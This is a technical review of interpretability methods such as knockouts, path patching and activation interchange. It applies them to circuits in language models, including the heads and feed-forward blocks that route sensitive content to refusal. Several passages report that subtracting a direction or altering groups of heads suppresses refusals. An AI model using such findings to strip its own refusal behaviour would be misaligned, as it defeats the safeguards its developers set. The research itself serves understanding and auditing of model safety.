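| A2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Removing T or A1 lowers what the later components add, but removing A1 or A2 never changes what T adds.

Any early component would show this one-way pattern, because later components can't affect earlier ones within a single forward pass. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that T starts the signal. The relevant evidence is how far the later outputs drop when T is removed. Removing almost any component disturbs the later ones a little, so this drop has to be compared with the effect of removing other components from similar layers.

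Frank ran this comparison in Qwen3-8B on 20 prompt pairs. Removing the gate reduced the selected later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5%. Removing ten random heads from similar depths, one at a time, reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. More than a third of the gate's apparent effect is therefore typical of any head at that depth. The gate had a larger effect than all ten controls, but there would be a one in eleven chance of this even if it were no different from them. The random heads may also have smaller outputs than the gate, so a stricter control would use heads with outputs of similar size.

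The final normalisation can distort a cascade too. In Gemma-2-2B, Frank's comparison set included two heads that come before the gate, so removing the gate can't change their outputs. Their scores still changed, by −0.0010 and +0.0004, probably because removing the gate altered the normalisation's divisor. The largest drop among the later heads was 0.0097, so the distortion was small in this case. Keeping the divisor from the original run would avoid it.

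A cascade also doesn't show that T responds to the cue, because zeroing a component with constant activity, such as G, can silence an amplifier too. Replacing T's activity with its activity from the matched prompt avoids this problem.

Later components may depend on a signal without depending on any one component that carries it. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates galaxies' redshifts, which indicate their distances. The network uses a galaxy's apparent size, and one head in the first block gives the best linear estimate of that size. Yet removing this head barely affected the redshift predictions, because other heads carry the same information.

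### Path patching

A cascade shows that A2 depends on T, but not whether A2 reads T's output directly or only through A1. Path patching tests these routes separately by changing what one component passes to another while leaving the other routes unchanged. In the example, T's signal can take three routes.

| Route cut | A1 adds | A2 adds | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
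| T to A1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| T to A2 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| T to the output | 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |

The losses add up to 16, which is T's total effect. They add up exactly only because every step in this circuit is linear.

Cutting the route from T to A1 also shows whether A1 detects the cue independently. If it did, it would still add 3 units after the cut. Here it adds nothing, so it was responding only to T. The same test on A2 requires cutting the route from A1 as well, because A1 also passes on T's signal.

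Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for language models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activity from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its activity from the second prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs.
3. Record what the receiving component would compute from this altered stream.
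4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and recompute everything after it.

The feed-forward blocks recompute in the second step, so a route that counts as direct may still pass through them.

Some later studies use the same name for a looser test. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the heads between the sender and the receiver respond to the change. In the example, changing T would then reduce A2's output to 0, a loss of 12 instead of 3, because this version includes the route through A1. As the paper acknowledges, such a score doesn't establish that two heads communicate directly.

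The sign of a path-patching score is not enough to show dependence either. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. One head in the first layer had a direct effect of +4.25, while four other heads had negative effects. The paper concludes that those four depend on the first head's signal. But one of them is in the same layer as the first head, and heads in the same layer run in parallel, so it can't read the first head's output. A head that works against the correct classification would also have a negative score. Changing the first head's output and measuring whether the other heads' outputs change would test the claim more directly.

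Blocking attention to the cue is another way to find out which layers read it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies tokens that make a model switch languages, which it calls triggers and this report calls the cue. Zeroing the keys and values at the cue's positions, one layer at a time, had the most effect at layers 0 and 17, so some head in layer 17 seems to take information from those positions again. That information may not be the cue itself, because earlier layers have also written to the stream there.

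### The Mary-and-John circuit, traced backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace GPT-2 small's circuit from the output back towards the input. Their second prompts contained three unrelated names.

Wang and colleagues first changed what each head sends directly to the logits. A few heads had a large effect, including three that raise the score of the right name, and they called these three name movers. From the last position, the name movers give an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary". To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through the heads' value and output matrices and then through the unembedding matrix. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

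Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". They changed what each earlier head contributes to the name movers' queries, which affect where the name movers attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. When the researchers patched all four routes at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four are called S-inhibition heads because they turn attention away from the sentence's subject, "John".

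These heads could be passing on the repeated name, its position or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. An altered sentence can invert a signal so that it points to "Mary" instead of "John", either by name or by position.

| Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
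| Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal has the larger effect, and the two effects roughly add up. If each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when inverted, the logit difference is approximately

$$2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

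The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching to their values identified four earlier heads that act at the second "John". Altering the position information in those heads' outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. The position signal therefore starts before the S-inhibition heads, although they do start the redirection of the name movers. The name movers are carriers that convert position information into a name.

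Wang and colleagues also hypothesized that three other early heads amplify the position signal by making the S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John". One of the three is in the first layer, where a head can't read any other head's output. It must respond directly to the repeated name, so it doesn't meet the definition of an amplifier, even if it helps the S-inhibition heads receive the signal.

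Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because of the self-repair described earlier. When Wang and colleagues repeated their first step on the damaged model, they found eight backup name movers that were not already in the circuit. A head that had worked against the right name now supported it. A map of which components depend on which therefore applies to the network as it was when tested.

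Measuring the damage from a removal is a poor way to identify backups. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and the eight documented backups, and GPT-2 small still chose the right name 71% of the time. When they instead removed the name movers and eight heads selected by another method, AtP\*, accuracy fell to 18%. Removing the AtP\* heads did more damage, but its effects on the model's output were less like those of removing the documented backups.

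The dependencies also vary with the prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For each attention head, they split the attention score into contributions from earlier components, then removed the most influential ones until the head's attention fell below a set level. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on which name came first, so averaging a dependence test over both name orders could mix two mechanisms. The calculation uses activity from a single run and doesn't recompute the whole network after each removal. It therefore identifies the components that support a head's attention on that run, but misses backups that would take over if those components were removed.

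### Scaling the trigger's output

A knockout compares a trigger's normal output with no output. To find out how a later component responds at other strengths, an analyst can multiply the trigger's output by several factors, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

In the original example, A1 adds 3 times what it reads. Now consider two variants. In the first, A1 still adds 3 times what it reads, but only if it reads at least 0.8 units. In the second, A1 works as a switch, adding exactly 3 units whenever it reads at least 0.8. A2 always adds 3 times what it reads. The final totals are as follows.

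| T's output | Proportional A1 | A1 with a threshold | A1 as a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 20 |

The three circuits behave identically when T's output is multiplied by 0 or 1, so a knockout can't distinguish them. Halving T's output reveals the threshold, and doubling it distinguishes the threshold from the switch.

The difference affects which components determine whether the behaviour occurs. If T adds 0.7 units, the proportional circuit reaches a total of 11.2, which is above the behaviour's threshold of 10. If A1 has a threshold, the total is only 2.8. A1 therefore helps determine whether the behaviour occurs in the second circuit, because its threshold can keep a weak signal from being amplified enough to cause it.

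This test has to measure what A1 writes, not just whether the behaviour occurs. Neither amplifier in the proportional circuit has a threshold, but the behaviour still appears suddenly once T adds 0.625 units. Normalisation can also make a component that responds in proportion to its input appear to level off. Most transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, so doubling a large vector in the stream less than doubles what the next component reads.

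Ahmad and colleagues ran a scaling test of this kind and found that most later components responded linearly. Frank ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, subtracting increasing amounts of the direction that separates sensitive prompts from harmless ones. On eight prompts about Tiananmen, refusals fell steadily from 100% to zero. This doesn't show whether the gate or the later heads respond in proportion, because the test changed the signal before the gate and measured only refusals. Refusals could also fall steadily if each prompt had a sharp threshold at a different strength. To locate a threshold, an analyst would have to scale the gate's output alone and record what each later head writes.

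### Separating where a head looks from what it copies

Attention-pattern patching shows whether an earlier component mainly changes where a head attends or what it copies. The analyst inserts the head's attention weights from one run into another and leaves the second run's values unchanged. If this has nearly the same effect as replacing the head's whole output, the head differs between the runs mainly in where it attends.

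Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this test in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* to study why language models give up correct answers. They gave the models factual questions with four options. One version of each prompt included a passage arguing for one wrong answer, while the matched version had a neutral sentence in its place. For the patching experiments, they kept only cases in which the passage had changed the model's answer from the right option to the promoted one.

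In each of four models, Sun and colleagues found one or two heads in the middle layers that had an unusually large influence on the answer, which they called decision heads. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the right answer rose when they replaced a decision head's activity with its activity from the neutral prompt.

| Model and head | Whole output replaced | Only attention weights replaced | Share of effect |
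|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.3 | 42.1 | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7 | 56.9 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 78% |
| Qwen3 4B, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 70% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from the heads' attention pattern. The heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the persuasive passage shifts their attention to the wrong one.

Sun and colleagues traced this redirection to a single direction in the stream at the option tokens. They removed the matching direction from the decision heads' keys, then added it back for one chosen option at different strengths. At eight standard deviations, Llama chose that option 56% of the time and Qwen 90%, compared with 25% by chance. Random directions and a matching change to the values, which left the attention weights unchanged, both had almost no effect. Eight standard deviations is a large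 change, so the result shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that ordinary persuasion shifts the model that far along it.

To find what writes this signal, Sun and colleagues needed prompts that differed less. They kept the persuasive passage but removed the name of the answer it promoted, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They then swapped the outputs of earlier attention layers between the two versions and tested the route to the answer in two ways:

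- **Freezing:** They swapped an earlier layer's output but held the decision heads' attention weights at their original values. This suppressed the change in the answer.
- **Replaying:** They copied only the resulting attention weights into a fresh run, without the earlier swap. This reproduced much of the change.

Freezing shows that the earlier layers need this route to have their usual effect, and replaying shows that the route alone can produce much of that effect. A knockout cascade would show only that the decision heads' output depends on the earlier layers. The route doesn't account for the whole effect, since including other heads from the middle layers usually explained more of it.

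Sun and colleagues also selected eight earlier heads in each model and swapped all eight at once. Each result is a share of the difference between the two versions in the probability of the right answer.

| Model | Named activity put into the unnamed run | Unnamed activity put into the named run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

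In Gemma, these eight heads are much closer to necessary than sufficient for the redirection, so it probably needs other components that also respond to the name. The heads are candidate triggers, but the evidence that they read the name themselves is limited. They give about 40% of their attention to the passage when attending from the text of the promoted option, and less than a third of that goes to the name. They may also be reading signals that earlier heads have written there.

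A decision head doesn't fit the definition of an amplifier, because it copies an option on every prompt and the earlier signal only changes which option it copies. It is closer to the name movers in GPT-2 small, which copy a name that other heads direct them to.

### Roles that depend on the other heads

Each of these tests changes a few components while the rest of the network works normally. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted every head in a model at once. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and left the model's weights unchanged. An optimiser then set the gates to maximise the probability of the correct text.

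One method fits a gate to each attention head twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stays high both times is facilitating, because the task seems to need it. If the gate stays low both times, the head is interfering, and if the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant.

When Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, many heads changed labels. These are the results for two Llama models.

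| Model and task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, syntax | 1.5% | 67.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 21.2% |

In the syntax task, the last two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 19% of the heads received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or hurt depending on which other heads are active. The "at least one run" figures make the roles look less stable than they usually are, because one unusual run out of ten is enough for a head to be counted. The mathematics task also has a much larger set of heads that help in every run.

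A head's label can change even if the head always responds to its input in the same way. The optimiser can keep either of two equivalent heads, and which one it keeps may differ between runs, as with redundant routes in a circuit search. A head that subtracts 8 units helps if another head has added 8 too many, but hurts if the optimiser has switched that other head off.

"Facilitating" and "interfering" therefore describe how a head affects performance in a particular state of the network, not what makes the head respond. In the example circuit, removing A1 changes how much A2 adds, but A2 is still an amplifier because it still multiplies its input by 3. In a real network, the multiplier may change with the input, so an analyst who reports a component's role should also report the prompts used and which other components were active.

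*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) still gives each head a single label, using the same three categories to choose which heads to adjust when correcting overconfident errors. Fixed labels may be adequate for this if they predict the effect of adjusting those heads together. But a label assigned with one set of heads active may not hold after an intervention changes that set, so it needs retesting in the altered model.

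## The refusal circuit in three language models

A study of refusal by Frank, an independent researcher, applied several of these tests to the same attention heads, so it shows how far the tests agree about a real circuit. Frank first asked four language models the same question about a politically sensitive event. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, showed that all four models had detected the topic by their middle layers. Yet one refused to answer, one gave the state's version of events, one gave the facts, and one made up an unrelated story. A model can therefore detect sensitive content without refusing to discuss it. Frank called the step between detection and response "routing" and looked for the components that turn detected content into a refusal.

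The probes' perfect accuracy was weak evidence on its own, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100%. Frank therefore trained each probe on all the political topics except one and tested it on the topic left out. Probes trained on the correct labels still scored 91% to 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

### The prompts and how the model answers them

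The main set has 120 matched pairs, eight for each of 15 topics that are politically sensitive in China. In one pair, the first question is what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the second is what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. In another, the questions are whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether Vladimir Putin is. A second set of 120 pairs matches harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form. Of the harmful requests, 88 come from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse, and the other 32 are handwritten.

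Frank found the Qwen3-8B circuit on 24 political pairs and then tested it on the main set. Qwen3-8B rarely refuses these prompts. A panel of three language models classed only 9 of its 120 normal replies as refusals, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. It classed 84 as factual and 17 as "steered" (slanted). In a separate run, two human raters counted more refusals, one finding 22 and the other 44. The circuit therefore concerns how the model handles sensitive political topics in general, and refusal is only one of the results.

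### Four methods

Frank used four methods, each of which measures something different.

| Method | What changes | What Frank measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | Nothing | How far each head's output favours refusal tokens over answer tokens |
| Directional intervention | One head's output along a direction linked to sensitive content | How probable the control prompt's reply becomes after the sensitive prompt |
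| Activation interchange | One head's activity, swapped between the matched prompts | The probability of the same reply, with swaps in both directions |
| Gate knockout | The gate's output, set to zero | The output attribution of selected later heads |

Frank called the second method ablation in the first version of the paper but renamed it in the latest version, because it reverses a head's output along the chosen direction instead of just removing it. As with the different doses that Ahmad and colleagues describe, its results aren't directly comparable with those of a knockout.

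Output attribution scored all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B and narrowed them to a list of candidates. Directional intervention then ranked candidates from that list, and interchange tested only the ten ranked highest.

### Results in Qwen3-8B

Frank calls head L17.H17 the gate (layer 17, head 17, both counted from zero). By output attribution, it ranked 149th of the 1,152 heads on the initial 24 pairs and 292nd on the full 120. On the sensitive prompts, its average direct contribution was small and negative (−0.041), compared with +0.168 for L22.H7, one of the proposed amplifiers.

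Directional intervention ranked L22.H7 first and L17.H17 sixth. Most of the other high-ranking heads were in layers 22 and 23, so this method also tended to rank the later heads highest.

L17.H17 stood out only in the interchange test. Its necessity was 1.13% of the gap between the matched prompts and its sufficiency was 0.34%, which gave it the highest product of the ten heads tested. To test whether this was chance, Frank randomly flipped the signs of both scores for each prompt pair and recalculated the products 10,000 times, recording the largest of the ten each time. If a head had no consistent effect, its real product would be similar to the random ones. L17.H17's product was about 41 times the average of the recorded values, and none of them matched it, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

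This test shows that the head's effect is consistent across prompts, but small. The percentages and the test statistic imply a gap of about 4.9 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token. Replacing the gate's activity closes about 0.055 nats of that gap, which makes each token of the control reply roughly 6% more probable.

The knockout, run on all 120 pairs, then showed how the direct contributions of six later heads changed without the gate.

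| Later head | Change after knockout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H7 | −0.0280 | −0.0365 to −0.0199 |
| L23.H2 | −0.0197 | −0.0275 to −0.0124 |
| L22.H5 | −0.0057 | −0.0096 to −0.0018 |
| L22.H4 | −0.0039 | −0.0076 to −0.0003 |
| L23.H3 | −0.0024 | −0.0047 to −0.0002 |
| L22.H6 | +0.0183 | +0.0130 to +0.0238 |

Five of the six heads contributed less, but L22.H7 and L23.H2 account for 80% of the combined fall. The intervals for L22.H4 and L23.H3 barely exclude zero and would probably include it if Frank had widened them to allow for testing six heads. L22.H6 contributed more, offsetting almost a third of the other heads' losses.

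In the earlier comparison with random heads, the gate's average effect was 10.5%, about three standard deviations above the random heads' average of 3.9%, so the gate influences these later heads more than a typical head at a similar depth does.

### Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B

Frank used the same four methods on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
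|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,152 | 768 | 208 |
| Proposed gate | L17.H17 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Necessity | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Later heads tested | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Clear fall after knockout | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Clear rise after knockout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gates in the two smaller models are easier to find. Each ranked first for both directional intervention and interchange, whereas in Qwen3-8B the two methods favoured different heads. Phi-4-mini's gate also has a larger direct effect, contributing 0.74 on harmful prompts, about half the 1.45 from L16.H13, which Frank calls the top amplifier. An analyst could therefore find it partly by output attribution, so Phi-4-mini is a weaker example of a trigger that attribution misses.

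L16.H13 is also a doubtful amplifier. Its contribution rose by 0.060 (interval 0.016 to 0.104) when Frank removed the gate, whereas a head that strengthens the gate's signal should contribute less when that signal disappears. L16.H13 may respond to something else, or the gate may normally suppress it. The three heads whose contributions did fall are much later, in layers 26 and 29.

In Gemma-2-2B, the first version of the paper counted three of five comparison heads as suppressed by the knockout, including one of the two that come before the gate. The latest version excludes the two heads before the gate. Of the remaining three, the knockout suppressed two and strengthened one.

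### Nine more models

Frank screened nine other models with up to 72 billion parameters, using the first three methods but no knockouts. In the first version of the paper, Frank presented the results as confirmation that all 12 models have the same arrangement of gate and amplifiers. In the latest version, Frank describes the heads found in the screen only as candidates for routing.

In each model, Frank selected the tested head with the largest sum of necessity and sufficiency, without requiring both to be positive. A head could therefore be selected for its necessity alone, and under Frank's own rule it would then look like an amplifier. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head had a necessity of 2.0% but a slightly negative sufficiency, and Frank does not count it as showing a trigger's pattern.

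A more basic problem is that the selected head in each of Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B is in the last layer. No attention head comes after it, so it can't start a signal for later heads to amplify. It can affect only the feed-forward block in the same layer and the output.

The choice of candidate also depends on the prompts and the method. Frank's candidate in Llama-3.2-3B was in layer 13 with 16 prompt pairs but in layer 27 with 120. The interchange candidate also had the largest effect under directional intervention in only two of the nine models, GLM-Z1-9B and Qwen3-32B. The screens therefore show that swapping a single head can have a measurable effect in many models, but not that those models share a circuit.

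### Whether L17.H17 is a trigger

Several findings fit the claim that L17.H17 is a trigger. Layers 15 and 16 of Qwen3-8B, just before the head, produce the signal that marks content as sensitive. In the first version, Frank reported that the head attends mainly to the relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the matched controls. The proposed amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. L17.H17 also has positive scores in both directions of the interchange, and at least two later heads clearly depend on it.

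However, the interchange score reflects the change of subject as well as refusal. A reply about the Berlin Wall would be improbable after a question about Tiananmen Square even if the model answered both questions freely, so part of the 4.9-nat gap comes from the different subject. A head that only passed on the name of the event could therefore score positively in both directions. For the same reason, 1.13% may understate the head's share of the gap due to refusal. The knockout is better evidence of a link with refusal because it measures how far later heads favour refusal tokens over answer tokens.

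The search could also have missed stronger triggers. Frank tested only ten of the 1,152 heads with interchange, and chose them through a process that began with output attribution, the method most likely to overlook a trigger. L17.H17 passed that first step, but a trigger with an even smaller direct effect might not have. The random sign-flip test doesn't address this, since it compares L17.H17 only with the other nine heads. In the first version, Frank also called the interchange ranking stable because the top ten heads stayed the same when the prompts were resampled, but they had to stay the same if that test also covered only ten heads.

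These measurements don't clearly separate the gate from the amplifiers. Like the gate, the later heads that Frank tested each contribute less than 1% at the output. Their necessity can also be similar. In the first version, L22.H7 had a necessity of 0.8%, compared with 1.1% for the gate. The case for different roles therefore depends heavily on the gate's sufficiency of 0.34%, but the example circuit shows that amplifiers can pass the sufficiency test too.

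The amplifiers also keep most of their output without the gate. In the first version, Frank reported that the five suppressed heads lost between 5% and 26% of their contributions, with L22.H7 losing 16.7%. Either they also receive the signal from other components, as amplifiers in the strict sense must, or they respond to the sensitive content themselves. The knockouts also don't show how the amplifiers' output reaches the heads in the last layers, which supply much of the final signal for refusal.

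Feed-forward blocks may be among the other sources. When Frank scored interchange by its effect along the probe direction, the strongest blocks had average effects of 5.2 to 8.7, ignoring sign, compared with about 2 for L17.H17. The comparison favours the blocks, because each contains thousands of neurons while L17.H17 is a single head, and it uses a different measure from the one that identified the gate. It does not show whether neurons in these blocks start the signal, strengthen it, or do both.

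Frank also split the prompts by how much of the direct signal came from feed-forward blocks. The gate kept most of its effect when the blocks contributed a larger share, averaging 1.84 on those 61 prompts and 2.22 on the other 59. This is evidence against the idea that the model uses either the gate or the blocks depending on the prompt, at least as measured along the probe direction.

### Effects on actual refusals

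These measurements all concern internal activity or the probability of a fixed reply. To see whether the gate affects what a model writes, Frank generated replies from Phi-4-mini with different heads altered. Two people who did not know which heads had changed scored 33 of the replies from each condition. They agreed on 194 of the 198 replies, and a third person settled the other four.

The model refused in all 33 cases when unaltered and in 32 when only the gate was removed. This rules out a large effect but not a moderate one, because a sample this small is compatible with a true fall of up to about 15 percentage points. Frank chose the subset after generating the replies, but without looking at the text or the results for each condition.

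Refusals fell clearly only when Frank altered groups of heads together. In Gemma-2-2B, even that had almost no effect, and the model refused 29 times out of 30 instead of 30. Altering heads that depend on each other therefore may not visibly change a model's behaviour.

Phi-4-mini's internal activity was also a poor guide to which replies would change. Across 96 altered runs, the change in the residual stream along a direction linked to harmful content correlated with refusal at 0.43. After Frank removed the average differences between conditions, the correlation was −0.09, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The internal measure helped distinguish interventions with large effects from those with small ones, but did not predict which prompts a given intervention would affect. The lack of correlation within conditions is uncertain, because in three of the five altered conditions nearly all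 replies fell into the same category.

### From "causally necessary" to a distributed cascade

Frank weakened the claims about the gate as the paper was revised. In the abstract of the April 2026 version, Frank wrote that interchange and knockouts "confirm it is causally necessary". Frank repeated the claim in the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference but had dropped it by October. In the latest version, Frank treats a head with positive scores in both directions as a trigger candidate on that measure, takes the knockouts as evidence that some later heads depend on the gate, and relies on generated replies for claims about behaviour.

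The original wording suggests that refusal would fail without the gate, which none of the experiments showed. The first version had already reported that removing a single head had no effect on Phi-4-mini's refusals, as scored by an automated classifier, and human scoring later supported that finding. The revision brought the claim closer to evidence the first version already contained.

Frank now describes the circuit as a localised trigger within a distributed cascade, meaning that the signal enters at an identifiable gate and many components carry it from there to the output. An experiment in Phi-4-mini gives this view some support. Swapping ten heads across five layers had 3.3 times the effect of swapping the gate alone, though the gate's effect was large for a single head.

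A distributed cascade doesn't by itself explain why refusals survive without the gate. In the example circuit, removing the only trigger reduces the signal to zero, however many amplifiers follow. If Phi-4-mini still refuses, something else must also be able to start the signal, either all the time or as a backup. In the first version, Frank described the circuit as a "distributed trigger with one dominant entry point", which fits the behavioural results better. L13.H7 would then be one part of the trigger, as L17.H17 may be in Qwen3-8B.

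### Related studies of refusal

There seems to be no direct replication of Frank's results, but other groups have studied the path from detection to refusal and give feed-forward blocks a larger role. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the output of each attention and feed-forward block. They also applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before and after each block to measure how much the block raised the logits of refusal tokens relative to those of compliance tokens.

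Harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 post-trained models, however, the feed-forward blocks added more to the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless prompts. After post-training, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the positive feed-forward contribution, up from 23% in the base models. The base models distinguished harmful prompts about as well as the post-trained models, so post-training mainly changed how the models used that information.

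These measurements alone can't establish that early attention causes the later contributions. A probe may detect information that the model never uses, and reading refusal through the unembedding matrix favours late components, as direct logit attribution does. Weng and colleagues therefore altered early attention outputs and measured how far the final refusal score moved. They then repeated the change while resetting the later feed-forward blocks to their original outputs. This removed much of the shift, substantially more than resetting later attention outputs did, so much of the effect of early attention passes through later feed-forward blocks.

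Frank's knockouts covered only the route from one attention head to others, so they may have missed the most important amplifiers. Frank attributes about 23% of the direct signal at Qwen3-8B's output to feed-forward blocks on the broad political set, but about 61% on prompts about a single topic. The balance between attention and feed-forward blocks evidently depends on the prompts, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

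The refusal circuit may also depend on training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compare models that had learned to refuse through different training methods. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated the circuit under every method tested. In Llama, attention heads dominated after one method and feed-forward blocks after another. A circuit found in one version of a model may therefore not carry over to another version with the same architecture.

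Testing heads as groups gives more support to the idea that some heads detect content and later ones promote refusal. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) studied six models, none of them among the three that Frank analysed in full. They used matched prompts that differed by one word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other. They selected as detection heads those that attended more to this word when it was harmful, and as refusal heads those whose output pointed along a direction typical of refusals.

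When Chu and colleagues swapped the activity of the detection heads as a group, the refusal heads' contribution in five of the six models changed by 19.5% to 34.6% in one direction of the swap and by 39.4% to 70.6% in the other. These figures are far larger than Frank's 1.1% for L17.H17, but they measure the effect of many heads on an internal signal rather than the effect of one head on the probability of a reply.

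Chu and colleagues also identified feed-forward neurons that write along the refusal direction. Removing these neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution more than removing the detection heads did, which again suggests that feed-forward blocks relay or strengthen much of the signal. It isn't clear which detection heads start that signal, because a head that attends to the harmful word may be reading a signal that earlier components left there.

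## How models detect an injected concept

In Frank's experiments, the cue was part of the prompt, so swapping a head's activity could also change the topic. Concept injection experiments avoid this problem by adding the cue directly to the model's activity and leaving the text unchanged. Researchers then ask the model whether it notices anything.

### The injection task

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the task of detecting an injected concept. To make a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded the residual stream on a prompt that expressed the concept and subtracted the stream on a control prompt. Adding this vector to the stream in a new conversation injects the concept. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength,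 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Naming an injected concept is less surprising than reporting that an injection has happened. A vector for "bread" may simply raise the score of the word "bread", but it has no obvious link to the answer "yes", so the model needs some further computation to report the injection. The report also has to come before the model writes anything about bread, or the model could infer the injection from its own words.

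*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this detection step in Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The researchers made vectors for 500 words. They told the model that they would inject a thought on half the trials, added a word's vector, multiplied by four, at layer 37, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Another language model judged the replies.

Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of the injected runs on average, and in none of the runs without an injection. Detection varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them. The absence of false alarms depends on details of the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples.

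### Features that hold the answer at "No"

Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 45 with its average from clean runs, where no concept was injected, lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any block. This block was also the only component that clearly raised detection when its activity from an injected run was copied into a clean one.

To look inside the feed-forward blocks, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a block using many learned features. They ranked the features by direct logit attribution, using the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, and took the 200 that pushed hardest towards "No" as candidate gates. The top gate, in layer 45, responds to phrases such as "can't say no" and to question-and-answer text where the answer is "No". It is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection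 gets stronger.

Because these gates produce a default answer, zeroing one in the injected run can hide its role in detection. Suppose a gate has an activity of 10 in the clean run and 2 in the injected run. Zeroing it in the injected run would lower its activity only from 2 to 0, removing what remains of its push towards "No". Detection might rise slightly, and the gate would seem irrelevant or even harmful to detection, although its fall from 10 to 2 may be what allowed the report.

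The researchers therefore "ablated" a feature by resetting it to its clean value. If $d$ is the direction the feature writes, they added

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{injected}})\, d$$

to the block's output. In the example, this adds 8 units of the gate's push towards "No". Despite its name, the procedure is the necessity half of activation interchange, not a knockout.

Resetting the top gates lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting the gates to their activity from injected runs raised detection in clean runs to at most 25.1%. The gates matter less for naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset.

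The researchers ran the same tests on the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes". Resetting them barely changed detection, and adding their injected activity to clean runs produced almost no detection. Looking for large direct contributions therefore worked well for finding the features that block the report, but poorly for finding what produces it. This may be partly because the attribution scores concern the words "Yes" and "No", while the judge scored whole replies. Some successful replies began with neither word, including one that opened with "Okay, wow!".

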